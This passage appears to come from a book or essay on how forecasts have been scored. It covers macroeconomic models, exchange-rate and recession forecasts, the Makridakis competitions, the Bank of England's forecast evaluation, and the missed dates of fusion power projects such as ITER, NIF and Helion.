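From the 1960s, economists replaced the bulletins with models of the whole economy, some with more than a hundred equations. *The ordinary business of macroeconometric modelling* (Backhouse and Cherrier, 2019) covers the work of the builders of one of the best known, the Fed-MIT-Penn model, from 1964 to 1974.

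To make a forecast, the modellers first wrote an equation for each part of the economy, such as household spending, investment or wages, and estimated its coefficients from past data. They then assumed future values for whatever the equations didn't explain, such as government spending, and solved all the equations together. Finally, they adjusted the results by hand where an equation had recently gone wrong.

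A model with two equations shows how an error in an assumption can produce a larger error in a forecast. Suppose households spend 100 plus 60% of national income, and national income is household spending plus the spending of business and government. If the forecaster assumes that business and government will spend 300, the forecast for income is (100 + 300) / 0.4 = 1,000. If they actually spend 320, income will be 1,050, so an error of 20 in the assumption produces an error of 50 in the forecast.

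A time-series model uses only the past values of the number it forecasts. The crudest one assumes that the next value will equal the latest, as *Forecasting With Statistical Models* (1978) explains. A slightly better one, an autoregression, assumes that part of any departure from the average will persist. If growth averages 3%, was 5% in the latest quarter, and usually keeps 40% of its departure from one quarter to the next, the forecast is 3.8% for the next quarter and 3.3% for the one after.

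Several economists tested the large models against such rules in 1972. Nelson (1972), in *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy*, found that the large model fitted the years used to build it better than simple equations did, but that the simple equations had smaller errors on later quarters for most of the variables he compared. Cooper (1972), in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, compared the available quarterly models and found that none consistently beat simple autoregressions. The modellers objected that Cooper had run the models mechanically, without the adjustments their operators would have made. The objection was reasonable, because hand adjustments did improve forecasts from some of the models, but it also meant that much of the skill belonged to the operators.

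The large models contained hundreds of coefficients, and each added some error because the modellers had only about twenty years of quarterly data to estimate it from. Forecasting with them also required forecasts of their inputs. Sims (1980) criticised the practice of specifying the models one equation at a time. An assumption that looked harmless in the equation for household spending could conflict with one in the equation for saving, although both describe the same decision.

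Robert Lucas made a more basic objection in 1976, in a paper on the use of these models to advise governments. The coefficients describe how people behaved under past policies, and people who understand a new policy will behave differently. Suppose that unemployment is 6% when inflation matches expectations, and one point lower for every point of unexpected inflation. While people expect 2% inflation, unemployment will be 4% when inflation is 4%. A government might then decide to keep inflation at 4% permanently. Workers and firms would come to expect 4% and set wages accordingly, and unemployment would return to 6% instead of staying at the 4% predicted from the old data.

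Lucas argued that good short-term forecasts were no evidence that a model could predict the effects of a change in policy, not that the models were useless for short-term forecasting. Diebold (1997), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, wrote that theory-based forecasting had declined along with the Keynesian theory behind it, while forecasting from statistical patterns had kept improving. He expected newer models, in which households and firms look ahead, to revive theory-based forecasting.

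### Exchange rates against "no change"

The large models could still blame their failures on bad inputs. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, designed a test that removed this excuse. They took three leading theories of exchange rates, which they combined in one equation:

s = a₀ + a₁Δm + a₂Δy + a₃Δr + a₄Δπ + a₅B + a₆B*

Here, s is the logarithm of the dollar price of a foreign currency. The next four terms are differences between the United States and the other country in money supply, income, short-term interest rates and expected inflation. B and B* are the two countries' accumulated trade balances. Two of the theories set some of the coefficients to zero, and the third uses them all.

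Meese and Rogoff estimated each model on monthly data from March 1973 to November 1976 and forecast the exchange rate one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They then added a month of data, estimated the model again and made new forecasts, continuing until June 1981. They gave the models the actual later values of inputs such as money, income and interest rates, which no real forecaster could have had. Their baseline was a "random walk", which forecasts no change from today's rate.

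None of the models beat the baseline in the main comparison. The table gives results at twelve months for a variant that used price levels instead of money supplies and incomes. The figures are root mean square errors, which measure the size of a typical error, and are roughly percentages.

| Exchange rate | No change | Flexible-price model | Sticky-price model | Sticky-price model with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
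| Dollar/mark | 13.0 | 15.3 | 16.9 | 17.5 |
| Dollar/yen | 18.3 | 21.8 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| Dollar/pound | 10.0 | 12.5 | 12.3 | 14.8 |
| Dollar against a basket | 8.7 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The models' errors were between 9% and 48% larger than those of a forecast of no change. The models looked much better when economists measured how well they fitted the data used to estimate them.

"No change" was a poor forecast, typically wrong by 18% for the yen after a year, but most alternatives were worse. A few variants beat it, including one that was 2% better for the dollar against a basket of currencies at twelve months. Averages of two forecasts sometimes beat it too, but no pair did so for more than one exchange rate, which suggests luck.

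Meese and Rogoff considered several explanations for the models' failure, including oil shocks, policy changes and poor measures of expected inflation. In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, they set the coefficients to values taken from theory, in case the problem was too little data. This sometimes helped at horizons beyond a year, but not at shorter ones. In *Was it Real?* (1985), they found that the models did "somewhat less badly" on the early 1980s.

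### Recessions missed, and one that never came

The most important economic forecast for most governments and businesses is whether a recession is coming. In 2001 Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined private economists' forecasts for 63 countries in the 1990s. The average forecast made a year ahead predicted two of the roughly 60 recessions.

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, extended the study to 1992–2014. They defined a recession as a calendar year in which the economy shrank, and found 153 in 1,306 yearly results. The table compares these with the average private forecast made in April of the year before.

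| | Recession | No recession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast a recession | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Forecast growth | 148 | 1,145 | 1,293 |
| Total | 153 | 1,153 | 1,306 |

These forecasts were right 88.1% of the time, and someone who always forecast growth would have been right 88.3%. G. K. Gilbert had made the same comparison for Finley's tornado forecasts in 1884. The 13 recession calls were somewhat informative, since 5 of them (38%) came true and only 12% of all years were recessions, but there were too few of them to matter.

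The forecasts improved as the recession approached. The average forecast made in October of the year before missed 139 of the 153 recessions. The one made in April of the recession year missed 69, and the one made that October missed 35. This last forecast made 68 errors, counting both missed recessions and false alarms, while always forecasting growth would have produced 153, so its skill score was 0.56. Much of this late skill came from data for months that had already passed. The IMF's forecasts performed almost identically, missing 147 recessions in April of the year before and 40 in October of the recession year.

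This comparison is harsher on forecasters than it looks. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance of a recession should still expect growth, so a central forecast can miss a recession without being careless. Selecting only recession years afterwards also guarantees that the forecasts will look too optimistic. A better test is whether forecasts for recession years were lower than forecasts for other years. An and colleagues found that the two sets of forecasts started almost the same, and that those for recession years began to drop below the others around the middle of the preceding year.

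They suggest that forecasters may lack information, or may lack the incentive to use it, since someone who wrongly calls a recession may lose more reputation than a correct call would earn. *Has Macro Forecasting Failed*, a 1992 assessment, similarly observed that customers always welcome forecasts of recovery. But forecasters miss booms too. Even in December of a boom year, their average forecast was about 1.5 points too low, which a reluctance to forecast bad news can hardly explain. This points to missing information, although forecasters' habit of revising in small steps probably contributes.

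In 2022 American forecasters made the opposite mistake. The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates at the fastest pace in four decades, and similar rises had often led to recessions. In October 2022 the economists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey put the chance of a recession within a year at 63% on average, and a Bloomberg Economics model put it at 100%. In 2023 the economy grew by more than 2% and unemployment stayed below 4%.

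On the Brier score, where lower is better, the economists' 63% forecast scores 0.40 and the model's 100% forecast scores 1. A forecast of 12%, the long-run rate from An and colleagues, would have scored 0.01. One such miss is weak evidence against the economists, who put their chance of being wrong at 37%. The model put its chance at zero, so the log score gives it an infinite penalty that later forecasts can't offset.

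### Archives, error bands and a test

In 1968 the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research began a quarterly survey of professional forecasters. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990 and still publishes every answer under a number instead of the forecaster's name. Forecasters can therefore be candid, but their bad forecasts stay on the record. The organisers also ask for probabilities, including the chance that the economy will shrink in the current quarter and in each of the next four.

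In 2009 Glenn Rudebusch and John Williams used that archive to compare the panel's recession forecasts with a simple rule based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. A recession has often followed when short-term rates rise above long-term ones. The panel did better than the rule for the quarter already under way but worse for three or four quarters ahead. Both gave false alarms in late 2022, when the panel put the chance of a shrinking economy in early 2023 at more than 40% and the rule pointed to a recession.

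The Federal Reserve releases its staff forecasts after about five years. The delay lets the staff write frankly without moving markets, and outsiders can still score the results. Christina and David Romer reported in 2000 that the staff's inflation forecasts had been clearly better than commercial ones. Later researchers found that the advantage had shrunk since the 1990s.

Forecasters also began to use past errors to show how wrong they might be. If forecasts made a year ahead have typically missed by 2 percentage points, a forecast of 3% growth becomes a range of 1% to 5%, which should contain the outcome about two-thirds of the time. The Bank of England started publishing a "fan chart" of inflation in 1996, with bands that widened for later dates. The Federal Reserve has published its average past errors alongside its projections since 2007.

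The next problem was to decide whether one forecaster's lower errors were luck. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test in 1995. For each period t, a tester calculates the difference d between the two forecasters' penalties, such as their squared errors. The test statistic is

DM = d̄ / √[(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + … + 2γ₍ₕ₋₁₎) / T]

where d̄ is the average difference, T is the number of forecasts and h is how many periods ahead they look. The term γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γ₁, γ₂ and so on measure how far differences one, two or more periods apart move together. If the forecasters are equally good, DM will be outside the range −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time in large samples.

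The extra γ terms matter because forecasts overlap. Someone who forecasts a year ahead every quarter will have four forecasts outstanding when an oil shock arrives, and all four will be wrong together. Suppose a tester compares two forecasters over 40 such forecasts, and the difference between their losses has an average of 0.7 and a variance of 4. If she treats the differences as independent, DM is 0.7 / √(4/40) = 2.2, and one forecaster seems better. If differences one, two and three quarters apart have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the sum in the brackets becomes 16 and DM falls to 1.1. Ten years of quarterly forecasts then provide only as much evidence as ten independent forecasts.

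### The Makridakis competitions

Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher, compared methods on a much larger scale. In each of his "M" competitions, the organisers gave entrants many series of past data, such as company sales or national output, and scored their forecasts of the values that followed. In most of the competitions the organisers withheld values they already had, but in M2 and M6 entrants had to forecast values that did not yet exist.

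| Competition | Series | Result |
|---|---|---|
| M1, 1982 | 1,001 | Simple smoothing, and averages of several methods, matched or beat complex ones |
| M2, 1993 | 29 | Simple smoothing did well, and experts with inside information did no better |
| M3, 2000 | 3,003 | The Theta method won, which is close to simple smoothing plus a trend |
| M4, 2018 | 100,000 | A combination of smoothing and a neural network won |
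| M5, 2020 | 42,840 | Machine-learning methods built on decision trees won |
| M6, 2022–23 | 100 shares and funds | About three-quarters of teams did worse than stating equal chances |

Smoothing moves the previous forecast part of the way towards each new figure. If the last forecast was 100, the actual value was 110 and the forecaster moves 30% of the way, the next forecast is 103. Statisticians were embarrassed that a rule this simple could match methods that took an expert hours to fit.

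The results changed as the data grew. In M4 the winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, was about 10% more accurate than the organisers' main baseline, an average of three smoothing methods. No entry that relied on machine learning alone beat that baseline. In M5, entrants forecast the daily sales of products at Walmart. The winner beat the best baseline by more than 20%, partly because one model could learn from thousands of similar products. In M6, entrants had to forecast share prices in real time, and most failed, as Cowles's forecasters had.

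The competitions measured how well methods forecast ordinary series over short periods. The organisers did not draw the M1 series at random, and few of those series contained anything as abrupt as a financial crisis. The results are a safer guide for a company restocking ten thousand products than for a finance ministry worried about the next recession.

### The Bank of England after Bernanke

In October 2022 British inflation reached 11.1%, against a target of 2%. The Bank of England's forecasts had been far too low, and the errors helped to prompt a review, according to the Economics Observatory. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to carry it out. He reported in April 2024 that the Bank's forecasting accuracy had worsened about as much as that of other large central banks.

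Bernanke recommended that Bank of England staff regularly identify and explain large forecast errors. He also recommended retiring the fan chart, using more scenarios and placing less emphasis on a central forecast that assumes interest rates will follow market expectations. Aikman and Barwell (2026), in *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers*, found that these last three proposals were among the main themes that outside economists took up, along with his criticism of the Bank's forecasting systems.

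The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) is its first response to that last recommendation. The staff scored the forecasts of 2015–2025 against several baselines, using only the data available when each forecast was made. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods, and the Bank has published the code. The table shows the typical error of a simple autoregression divided by the Bank's own. A figure above 1 means the Bank did better.

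| | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GDP growth | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The Bank was far better than the simple rule at estimating inflation and growth in the current quarter and somewhat better a year ahead, but it had no advantage at two and three years. The simple rule was much better at estimating unemployment in the current quarter, partly because the government kept changing the end date of its pandemic job-support scheme. The Bank's errors were close to the average of outside forecasters'. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) had also found that the inflation forecasts remained accurate compared with common baselines, despite the large errors.

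The evaluators also ran COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model and a forward-looking model of the kind Diebold had hoped for, without any staff adjustments. Its inflation errors two and three years ahead were about 10% smaller than those of the published forecasts. But the staff used the 2025 version, whose treatment of energy prices they had improved after the 2022 shock, so its design benefits from hindsight even though they estimated its coefficients only from earlier data.

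The evaluation also examined the Bank's worst forecast error. In August 2021 the Bank forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of that year. Inflation averaged 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the forecast for that quarter. The Bank had assumed a gas price for the third quarter of 2022 that was 77% below the actual one. When staff gave COMPASS the true energy prices, about half the error disappeared. They attribute most of the rest to other global shocks.

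Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets British interest rates, cited this result in his 2026 speech *Central reservations*. He argued that conditional forecasts are always "what-if" exercises and will justifiably miss if the assumed conditions don't occur. This is fair for the peak, but it explains less of what followed. The Bank's forecasts for inflation and wages two and three years ahead were repeatedly too low after 2022, when the Bank already knew about the energy shock.

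### Whether scoring made forecasts better

Scoring has made forecasters more honest. Cowles found many forecasts so vague that forecasters could argue afterwards about what they had meant. The Bank of England now publishes its average errors, its biases and the code for calculating them. It also now presents its central forecast only as a "reasonable baseline" that a majority of its rate-setters accept, and no longer as their best collective judgement.

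An honest statement of uncertainty can still be wrong. Between 2015 and 2019, the Bank's typical error on inflation a year ahead was 0.6 percentage points. A 95% range built from those errors in 2021 would have allowed about 1.2 points either side of the forecast. Between 2022 and 2025, the typical error was 3.7 points. Past errors show how uncertain forecasts were under past conditions, and a forecaster has to judge separately how likely those conditions are to continue.

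Scenarios avoid false precision, but they are hard to score. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report February 2026* includes a section on risks and sensitivities and an annex of policy simulations alongside the central projection. A scenario shows what would follow if, for example, energy prices stayed high. Unless the forecaster also states how likely that is, no outcome can count against the scenario. The fan chart had many faults, but outsiders could check how often inflation fell inside each band.

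There is less evidence that scoring improved skill. An and colleagues compared recessions before the global financial crisis with those during and after it. In April of the year before a recession, the average private forecast missed all 70 of the earlier recessions and 78 of the 83 later ones. In April of the recession year itself, it missed 64% of the earlier recessions and 29% of the later ones. But many of the later recessions came in 2009, when the crisis was already obvious by April. Nearly 50 countries were in recession that year, according to Ahir and Loungani's *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*.

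The Bank has been slow to correct a known fault in its unemployment forecasts. In 2015 its own evaluation office reported that they were persistently too high. Over the following decade they were still too high on average at every horizon, and in 2015–2019 the three-year-ahead forecasts overshot by a full percentage point. The 2026 evaluation also found that staff could have predicted some of their later revisions from earlier ones, which means they were adjusting too slowly to news. Nobody had to act on the 2015 finding, and forecasters could attribute each new miss to a new event.

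Scoring has helped most where forecasters get results quickly and have many similar cases to learn from, as in the M5 sales competition. Economists have also become good at estimating the current quarter from surveys and monthly data. But the Bank's forecasts of inflation and growth two or three years ahead are still no more accurate than a rule that uses only the past values of each series.

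## Fusion power forecasts

Economists can check a growth forecast within months, whereas physicists have been forecasting fusion power since the 1950s and, as of late 2026, no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. But the physicists also gave dates for many intermediate steps, and enough of those dates have passed to judge the forecasts.

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which fuse into helium and a neutron. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons. Some machines hold the plasma with magnets, usually in a doughnut-shaped chamber called a tokamak. Others crush a pellet of fuel with lasers so fast that it burns before it can fly apart.

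### From hot plasma to power plant

In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer at the British laboratory at Harwell, worked out how well a reactor must hold its heat. A plasma of density n and temperature T contains thermal energy 3nT per cubic metre. If it loses that energy over a typical time τ, it loses 3nT/τ every second. Fusion puts heat back at a rate of (n²/4) × ⟨σv⟩ × E. Here ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature, and E is the energy of the new helium nucleus, which stays in the plasma while the neutron escapes. The plasma keeps itself hot, a state that physicists call ignition, when the two rates match:

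nτ = 12T / (⟨σv⟩ × E)

Physicists compare fusion machines by their triple product, nTτ, which is the plasma's density times its temperature times its energy confinement time. At about 170 million degrees, ignition needs a triple product of roughly 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. A tokamak plasma is about 250,000 times thinner than air, so it would have to hold its heat for about two seconds.

A reactor can also run below ignition if operators keep heating the plasma from outside. Scientific gain, or Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy delivered to the fuel. If we ignore the energy the plasma radiates away, the triple product needed for a given Q is proportional to 1 / (0.2 + 1/Q), where 0.2 is the helium's share of the fusion energy. Breakeven (Q = 1) therefore takes a sixth of the triple product needed for ignition, and Q = 10 takes two-thirds.

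The triple product can overstate how close an experiment is to breakeven when the fuel is too cold. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, warn that higher density can make up for a short confinement time, but neither density nor confinement time can make up for a low temperature. MagLIF, an American experiment, passed a triple product of 10²¹, about breakeven for a hot tokamak, but its fuel was only about 30 million degrees.

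Engineering gain is the electricity a plant generates divided by the electricity it uses, and it is much harder to raise above 1 than Q. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, should release 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, for a Q of 10. According to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), it may need another 300 megawatts of electricity to run, and it will generate none. Turbines that turned 40% of the fusion power into electricity would generate 200 megawatts, so the engineering gain would be at most two-thirds.

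A power plant also has to run for years, make its own tritium from lithium and sell electricity at a price people will pay. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) describes the Lawson criterion as one of many equally important factors in whether a design becomes commercially viable. A forecast of "fusion" could therefore refer to at least four different events, possibly decades apart.

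### Early promises

In August 1955 Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic energy programme, opened a United Nations conference in Geneva by predicting that someone would find a way to release fusion energy in a controlled manner "within the next two decades". He didn't make the prediction conditional on funding. By 1975 nobody had done it. How late the prediction was depends on what he meant by releasing fusion energy. The European tokamak JET produced more than a megawatt of fusion power in 1991, sixteen years after his deadline, but no laboratory got more fusion energy out than it put into the fuel until 2022.

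In January 1958, British physicists at Harwell thought they had taken a first step towards fusion power. Their machine, ZETA, gave off neutrons when they passed a large current through deuterium, and they reported temperatures of up to 5 million degrees. Sir John Cockcroft, the laboratory's director, told reporters he was 90% certain the neutrons came from fusion in the hot gas. Those neutrons should have had the same energy in every direction, but a colleague, Basil Rose, found that their energy depended on the direction of the current. Electric fields inside the unstable plasma had accelerated a few nuclei into the rest, which produces neutrons but can't produce useful power. Harwell withdrew the claim in May. Cockcroft's 90% estimate has a Brier score of 0.81, where 1 is the worst possible.

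In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration made the most careful of the early forecasts, giving dates for a demonstration power plant at five levels of funding.

| Funding level | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|
| 1. Roughly constant | Possibly never |
| 2. Moderate growth | 2005 |
| 3. Aggressive | 1998 |
| 4. Accelerated | 1993 |
| 5. As much as the programme could use | 1990 |

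In October 1980 President Carter signed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which set a goal of building a demonstration plant by the end of the century. Its supporters expected this to cost about $20 billion over twenty years. The act only authorised the spending, and Congress, which had to vote the money separately each year, never voted enough. By the 1990s, inflation-adjusted American spending on magnetic fusion was below even the lowest level in the 1976 plan, and nobody had built the plant.

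This outcome is consistent with the 1976 plan, whose planners had warned that fusion might never arrive at the lowest funding level. We can't infer from it whether the higher levels would have produced a plant by 1990 or 2005.

### The National Ignition Facility

The US National Ignition Facility, a laser in California completed in 2009, is a better test because it was funded. Its managers aimed to reach ignition by the end of September 2012, and computer simulations suggested that they would. By then, the best shots had produced fusion energy equal to about a thousandth of the laser energy. The fuel capsules had imploded unevenly, and material from their shells had mixed into the fuel and cooled it.

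Researchers spent the next decade changing the capsules, the laser pulses and the metal can that surrounds each capsule. Wurzel and Hsu report that a shot on 8 August 2021 ignited the hot centre of the fuel, and the burn began to spread. This met one definition of ignition but not the one used by the US National Academies, which requires more fusion energy than laser energy. A shot on 5 December 2022 met both, with a Q of 1.5. By April 2025 the record Q was 4.13.

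The forecast was wrong by nine or ten years, depending on the definition. The facility is still far from generating electricity. Its lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, and the record shot released 8.6 megajoules, about 3% as much.

### ITER's receding dates

ITER's governing council has approved several schedules since construction began in 2010. According to World Nuclear News, the original target for first plasma, when operators first switch the machine on, was 2018. The table starts with the July 2010 schedule, reported in NEI Magazine's *ITER schedule approved, first plasma due by 2019*.

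| Schedule | First operation | Years ahead | Deuterium–tritium fuel | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | November 2019 | 9 | March 2027 | 17 |
| June 2016 | December 2025 | 9½ | 2035 | 19 |
| June 2024 | 2034 | 10 | 2039 | 15 |

The last of these schedules came fourteen years after the first, but the planned start of operation with deuterium and tritium was only about two years closer. According to NEI Magazine, the council called the 2016 schedule "challenging but technically achievable". By October 2020 the project's managers were saying publicly that they would miss the 2025 date, but they did not replace it until 2024.

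The size of ITER's latest delay depends on the milestone. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* compares the 2025 date for first plasma with the 2034 start of research. ITER (2024) objects that the 2025 first plasma would have been a brief test with under 1% of the full current and little scientific value, whereas a much more complete machine will begin 27 months of research in 2034. Full magnetic energy has slipped by three years, from 2033 to 2036, and deuterium–tritium operation by four. Both accounts are accurate, but managers dropped the first-plasma milestone, which slipped most.

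Since then the project has kept to its new plan. ITER (2025) reported that its schedule performance index, which divides the work completed by the work scheduled to be complete, was above 1 in 2024 and 2025. Workers installed the seventh of the tokamak's nine main modules on 25–26 November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), and the last two should follow by the middle of 2027. This is good evidence that the managers can now plan assembly work, but weaker evidence about the 2039 date, because they have yet to join the modules together and get the whole machine running.

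### The private companies

Fusion start-ups have promised much faster progress. They raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to a *Financial Times* extract in nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth* (2026).

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-funded fusion company. It has raised $4 billion, about 30% of all the capital fusion companies have attracted, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). Its tokamak, SPARC, relies on unusually strong magnets to get a high gain from a small machine. In 2021 the company aimed to finish SPARC in 2025. In August 2026 its chief executive said SPARC was "about 80% complete", according to Trabish's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (2026).

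CFS still expects SPARC to pass Q = 1. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the company's blog, Shankland (2026) says operation will start "in coming months" with low-power plasmas. CFS designed SPARC for a Q above 10, so the machine could fall well short of its design and still pass Q = 1. The company has also tested 13 of the main magnets, the part that outside reviewers doubted most. It plans to connect a 400-megawatt power plant, ARC, to the grid in the early 2030s. That would leave at most a few years to learn from SPARC and build a plant that also makes its own tritium.

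Helion, a company in Washington state, made bolder promises but has since changed them, according to *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026). The company first said its Polaris prototype could produce net electricity, meaning more than it consumes, as soon as 2024. As of September 2026, no fusion experiment had done so. Helion now aims only to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", in any amount, and says "net electricity" was poorly defined. Neuhauser notes that the term is common in the industry and has a specific meaning.

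Helion also removed from its website a prediction that its first power plant, Orion, would produce electricity by 2028. The company now promises "initial operations" that year without defining them, and an executive has said that Orion won't reach full power before 2029 or 2030. Brian Brady maintained his Peruvian earthquake prediction by moving its date, while Helion has partly kept its date but weakened the predicted event, which is harder for outsiders to notice.

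Two physicists have also questioned Helion's design. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Karl Lackner found that the fuel nuclei probably can't stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as the design requires. Helion replies that it can recover energy more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and before the nuclei cool. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because Helion publishes less about its research than its rivals do.

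Governments are setting dates as well. *EU unveils fusion energy roadmap* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Commission published a strategy in December 2026 that aims to commercialise fusion by 2034. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, told the *Financial Times* that connecting a fusion plant to the grid "will never happen" in the next five to ten years. He also has an interest in the forecast, since ITER would look slow if the start-ups were right.

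### Is fusion always 30 years away?

According to an old joke, fusion is 30 years away and always will be. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) offers a version from his 60 years in the field. When the research programmes were ten years old, the reactor was ten years away. After twenty years, it was twenty years away, and so on.

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tried to test the joke that fusion is always decades away. They found 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that stated how far away fusion was, and fitted curves to the estimates. They report the following times, in years from 2022, until a first plant feeds the grid. The last column adds the two numbers.

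| Year | Years away | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

One study of fusion forecasts concludes that the saying that fusion is always decades away is wrong, since the forecast wait has been shrinking and progress is accelerating. The implied date for fusion power did slip by 29 years between 1992 and 2012 and then stopped moving, as we would expect if the forecasts had become more realistic.

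Only one source about a first plant dates from before 2000, a 1989 paper containing the words "Fusion energy was 10 or 20 years away", so the 1992 figure depends almost entirely on that paper and the shape of the curve. The researchers also counted jokes as forecasts, reasoning that an author who repeats one probably shares the sentiment. About a dozen entries are versions of the saying that fusion is always decades away. One is a 2011 book written to dispel the idea that fusion is always 50 years away, which they entered as a forecast of 50 years. Because the data include the joke, the review is a poor test of whether it is true.

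In straight-line fits to the same data, the predicted time to a first plant falls by 0.25 years per year, and the predicted time to a commercial plant falls by 0.43. If the forecasts had been accurate, both would have fallen by one year per year. Extending the lines gives arrival dates of about 2105 for a first plant and 2100 for a commercial one. But neither slope is statistically distinguishable from zero, so these dates mainly reflect how slowly the predicted times have shrunk. Takeda is also chief strategist of a fusion start-up, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away?*. However, the paper lists every source, so anyone can redo the analysis.

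One of the more cautious forecasts on Takeda and colleagues' list comes from a 1989 report by a committee led by John Holdren. It put large-scale commercial use at 2015 at the earliest and "probably 2030 and beyond". Later events have not contradicted it.

### A trend that stopped

Physicists made rapid, measured progress while the forecasts were slipping. Between the late 1960s and the mid-1990s they raised the best triple product by a factor of thousands, doubling it roughly every two years. They often compared this growth with that of the number of transistors on a chip.

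Tokamaks then stopped setting records for triple product and Q. Wurzel and Hsu date the highest triple product in a tokamak to 1996, in the American machine TFTR, and the highest Q to 1997, when JET reached about two-thirds. JET later set records for total energy, with 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 in 2023, but at a Q of only 0.33 and 0.37. Researchers designed those runs to last longer and to prepare for ITER, not to raise Q.

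Someone who extended the trend in tokamak performance in 1996 would have expected tokamaks to reach ignition conditions within about five years. They still have not. The trend had depended on each generation being larger and more expensive than the last, and the next machine, ITER, with nearly ten times the volume of any existing tokamak, has taken decades to agree on and build.

The triple product also stops being a useful measure of progress in laser fusion once the fuel ignites. The National Ignition Facility's best shots have a lower triple product than some earlier ones, because the burning fuel flies apart sooner. Even a correct forecast of the triple product would have been little help in forecasting fusion electricity, which depends on turbines, materials, tritium and cost.

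### Why the dates slipped

Fusion researchers often blame missed forecasts on a lack of money. The history of the 1976 plan and the gap in tokamak records after 1997 support this explanation. A lack of funding probably explains why the United States had no demonstration plant by 2000.

A lack of funding can't explain why projects that did get their money missed their own targets. Congress paid for TFTR to reach breakeven, but its best Q was about 0.27. The National Ignition Facility was built and funded but missed its target by a decade. ITER's members kept paying while its dates slipped. Helion raised $500 million when it announced its 2024 goal for Polaris, and it missed that goal. These are well-known cases, and a full list might include funded projects that finished on time, but they are the fairest tests we have of forecasts that depended on funding.

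Many of these forecasts failed because the forecasters did not yet understand the physics. ZETA's plasma was unstable, heat leaked out of tokamaks through turbulence faster than early theory allowed, and simulations of laser implosions were too optimistic. The causes at ITER were more ordinary. Its management lists the pandemic, components that were harder to make than expected, quality problems and overly optimistic planning. A presentation by Bécoulet more bluntly lists "unrealistic plans".

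Forecasters who are applying for funds have a reason to be optimistic. Helion's early dates helped it raise $1.5 billion, according to Neuhauser, and a planner who asked Congress for money had to offer something in return. But this motive doesn't prove that the forecasts were biased. A better test would compare the dates given by people raising money with those given by equally expert people who weren't. Takeda and colleagues did not sort their sources this way. The Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), by a sceptic with long experience, disputes that commercial fusion could arrive within 10 to 20 years.

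Funding and physics are also hard to separate as explanations for missed forecasts. Funders lose patience when results disappoint, so a lack of funding may be partly a consequence of earlier forecasts that failed. And physicists can't find out how hard the next step is until somebody pays for the machine.

One way to score a forecast that depends on funding is to count the time from when the money arrives. A company could state, for example, that it has a 70% chance of reaching Q = 1 within five years of raising a billion dollars. The forecast would be scored only if the company raised the money, so it couldn't blame a miss on its funders. Planners can make such forecasts for several budgets at once. The American plan of 1976 came close to this, but it didn't include a probability for each date or an estimate of how likely Congress was to choose each budget.

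### Nobody keeps the record

Fusion appears to have no counterpart to CSEP, the network of centres that test earthquake forecasts. Takeda and colleagues had to find old forecasts with keyword searches, probably because no one had kept an archive. ITER measures its progress against its own schedule, and this measure resets whenever the council approves a new one. The US Department of Energy pays some companies only after they reach agreed milestones, which is a real test, but one designed to decide payments rather than compare forecasts.

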